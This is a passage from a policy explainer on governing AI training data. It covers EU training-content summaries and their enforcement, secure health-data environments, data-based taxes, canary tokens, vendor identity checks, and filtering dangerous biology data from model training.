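| Synthetic data | Names of the models that made it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | How much it used |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. A provider therefore never has to name more than 33 public text datasets. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would not have to name any dataset smaller than 300 billion tokens. The virus collection in the earlier example is 3,000 times smaller than that threshold.

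A dataset bought on a Chinese exchange would be almost invisible too. If the seller had licensed it on behalf of the rights holders, the provider would only have to tick a box and name the type of content. Otherwise, it could describe the dataset in general terms.

The European Commission says these limits protect trade secrets, and that rights holders who license their work already know about the deal. This reasoning suits the summary's main purpose, which is to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. It is weak if the summary is used as a safety tool, because the public doesn't know about private datasets.

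Good marks for completing the form are therefore weak evidence of openness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) graded the earliest summaries against 242 criteria. Bria AI, which makes image models, earned an A for usefulness and a B+ for transparency, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The lowest marks, a D and an F, went to a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft had answered a question about training on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

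### How the EU enforces the summaries

The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the rule since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

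Enforcement seems to have had some effect. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, besides the Phi-4 document, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. AIAL, the research group two of them belong to, later counted 80. Some of the increase may come from better searching, because providers publish the summaries in different places under different names.

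The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary, how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

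The AI Office can privately obtain more information about training data than the public summary contains. The AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation on the type and origin of their training data and on how they obtained and selected it. They must give this documentation to the office on request. But the office will not check whether a model was trained on a specific work or dataset. Martino Lena argues that the office depends on definitions that providers partly write, including the meaning of "frontier". Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would let officials ask about data during training.

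The AI Office has opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers, which may reveal more about hidden data than more dramatic measures. Employees who assemble training data know which sources are missing from a summary, and officials could use their reports to decide which documents to demand.

The summary also comes too late for the EU to use it to stop a training run. A provider must publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market, or by August 2027 if the model was released before August 2025. By then training is over, and people may already have downloaded the model if its weights are open. The EU can still keep the company from selling the model in Europe.

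### Permits and logs for health data

The secure environments that the EU's health data regulation requires will produce much better records. Each user has an individual identity, and the operator must log who entered and what they did. The operator must keep these logs for as long as they are needed for auditing, and the access logs for at least a year. It also controls what data leaves the environment.

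An official could therefore establish which records a model was trained on, who trained it and when. This is also the only one of the arrangements that lets officials refuse both the application and the developer's later request to take the trained model out.

However, these environments will cover only a small part of the data behind any frontier model, and developers will use them only if they contain something worth the inconvenience. Requiring developers to do all their training in one would take an environment as large as the developer's own data center, with government supervisors inside it.

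### Paying companies to keep records

A data dividend could give companies a financial reason to document their data. Under the proposed tax on unexplained capability, a company would pay for any data it left undocumented, whereas an ordinary disclosure rule works only if an official notices the omission.

The records would probably be better than the EU's summaries, because a company claiming a tax reduction would have to show what each dataset contributed. But the incentive to document data is weakest for the data that worries safety regulators most. Suppose a company owes $1 billion in tax, and one embarrassing dataset accounts for 0.1 percent of its model's abilities. Documenting that dataset would save at most $1 million. Most companies would rather pay the extra tax than disclose it, and they could still claim the full reduction for their other datasets.

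Legislators could close this gap by reducing the tax only for companies that list all their data and by penalizing omissions. The tax would then work as a disclosure rule with a reward, and auditors would still need a way to find omissions. The tax also comes due after a company has earned money from a model, so it gives officials no chance to stop the training. A group that trained a dangerous model without selling it would owe nothing. The other dividend plans would give companies much less reason to keep records.

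### Comparing data with computing power

Governments could try to control data as they control the chips that train AI. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) made an early case for this in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They accepted that data is harder to control than chips, but argued that governments could still intervene with the people who produce, collect, sell and train on it.

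Computing power is well suited to regulation because officials can detect, withhold and count it, and only a few firms supply it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this argument to Sastry and colleagues (2024).

| Test | Computing power | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials detect it? | Yes, because a frontier run needs a large building, thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity | Rarely, because 12 trillion tokens of text fit on two or three large hard drives |
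| Can a supplier withhold it? | Yes, because a buyer without chips cannot copy someone else's | Only until somebody shares a copy |
| Can officials count it? | Yes, in chips and in calculations performed | They can count tokens, but the number reveals little about value or danger |
| Do only a few firms supply it? | Yes, a handful of firms design and make the chips and the equipment behind them | No for web text, but partly for expert data |

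Data does worse on every test, though some kinds do better than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies company records and biometric data as possible to withhold, browsing and location data as partly possible, and open government data as impossible to withhold. Expert data is the most promising kind for regulators because its makers produce it to order and only a few large vendors supply the leading developers.

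But computing power is a poor guide to some risks. According to *The Conscience Fallacy*, even fairly small models can match larger ones when developers train them on sufficiently specific data. A rule that applies only above a computing threshold would not cover a small model trained on well-chosen data from virus experiments. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) likewise calls it outdated to assume that the largest models create the risk. Developers can also spread a training run over many sites, as in federated learning, although this is still awkward for very large models.

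*Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy, 2025) points out that synthetic data weakens both kinds of control. A developer that generates its own data has no outside seller for officials to question. If the generated data is also better suited to the task, the developer may need less computing power to train an equally capable model.

Limits on chips can restrict who trains the most capable general models, while limits on data matter most for narrow, dangerous abilities that need little computing power and depend on information that is hard to get.

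### What officials still can't see

Regulators can see little of four kinds of data. The first is crawled web pages. A site owner can see a crawler's visit in the site's logs, but usually cannot tell whether the developer kept the page or trained on it. The second is data that developers buy under private contracts, which almost no official sees unless an investigation turns it up. The third is users' chats and coding sessions, which never leave the company that collected them. The fourth is copies of data. A log of the original sale does not show what happened to the file afterwards, so copying makes any record of the other three kinds less reliable.

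Hausenloy and colleagues surveyed 15 ways to govern data and focused on five: hidden markers called canary tokens, filters for malicious content, compulsory reporting, better security for datasets, and identity checks on vendors' customers. Reporting has made the most progress in law, through the summaries the EU requires, but the requirement applies to developers, not their vendors.

Canary tokens can help detect training on crawled pages and copies. A publisher hides a random string, such as a nine-digit number, in its text. After a developer releases a model, the publisher compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to other nine-digit numbers. There are a billion possibilities, so the planted number has only a one-in-a-million chance of ranking among the 1,000 most likely by luck. A ranking that high is strong evidence that the model was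 trained on the text.

The method has several limits. A model often fails to memorize a string that appears only once, so a negative result does not prove that the string was absent from the training data. Developers can filter out odd strings. The publisher also needs detailed access to the model's predictions, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A positive result does not show where the developer got the copy, which may have been downloaded from a third party.

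Identity checks by vendors look more practical. Large recruiters of experts know their customers and what each one wants. An unknown buyer asking for 10,000 worked problems in virology would stand out, and a vendor could refuse or report the order. Governments have not yet made much use of such checks, as American vendors' sales to Chinese developers show. A determined buyer could hire a few experts itself, but finding them would take time and might attract attention.

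Regulators could also require audits of training data. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that companies or outside auditors use automated classifiers to search datasets for material likely to produce dangerous abilities, and remove it. It recommends keeping the legal requirement general for now, because researchers do not fully understand which data creates which risks. It also warns that standard-setting bodies may lack the expertise and access to find problems on their own.

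### Controlling only the dangerous data

Controlling a few dangerous datasets is more realistic than controlling all training data, because officials would not need to know about trillions of ordinary web pages. *Data-Centric AI Governance* adds that regulators could apply existing laws on sensitive data instead of inventing a new system.

Later experiments partly support this idea. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pre-training data of language models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. The models performed as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on as many as 300 million tokens about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model with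 access to a search engine would need other safeguards.

The evidence is less encouraging for models that learn from DNA instead of text. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 genome model, and published the model for anyone to download. James Black and colleagues then trained it further on 110 viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting the genomes of viruses it had never seen, and showed a modest ability to identify mutations that help the coronavirus escape immunity. The researchers could do this because the virus genomes left out of Evo 2's training data are still available in public databases.

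Controls are therefore more promising for unpublished data. The most worrying examples are probably laboratory measurements that link specific mutations to how easily a virus spreads or how severe a disease it causes. These measurements do better on the four tests than web text does. Few laboratories can produce them, governments pay for much of the work, and funders know what experiments they have approved. Funders can withhold the results because no copies are circulating yet. Officials would need to keep a list of the restricted kinds of data, but would not need to count the data.

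A restricted dataset could be kept in a secure environment like the one the EU plans for health records, with separate approval required to take out a trained model.

Such a system could slow vaccine development, because developers need many of the same measurements, and waiting months for a permit during an outbreak could lead to deaths. Officials would also have to decide in advance which data is dangerous, and would probably restrict some harmless work while missing some that is dangerous. China's negative list shows a further risk, because a government that can ban trade in hazardous data can put politically inconvenient data on the same list. An independent panel of scientists and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

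One country's controls would fail if a laboratory elsewhere published similar results. The main funders of pathogen research would have to agree on what to restrict and who outside their countries could apply for access.
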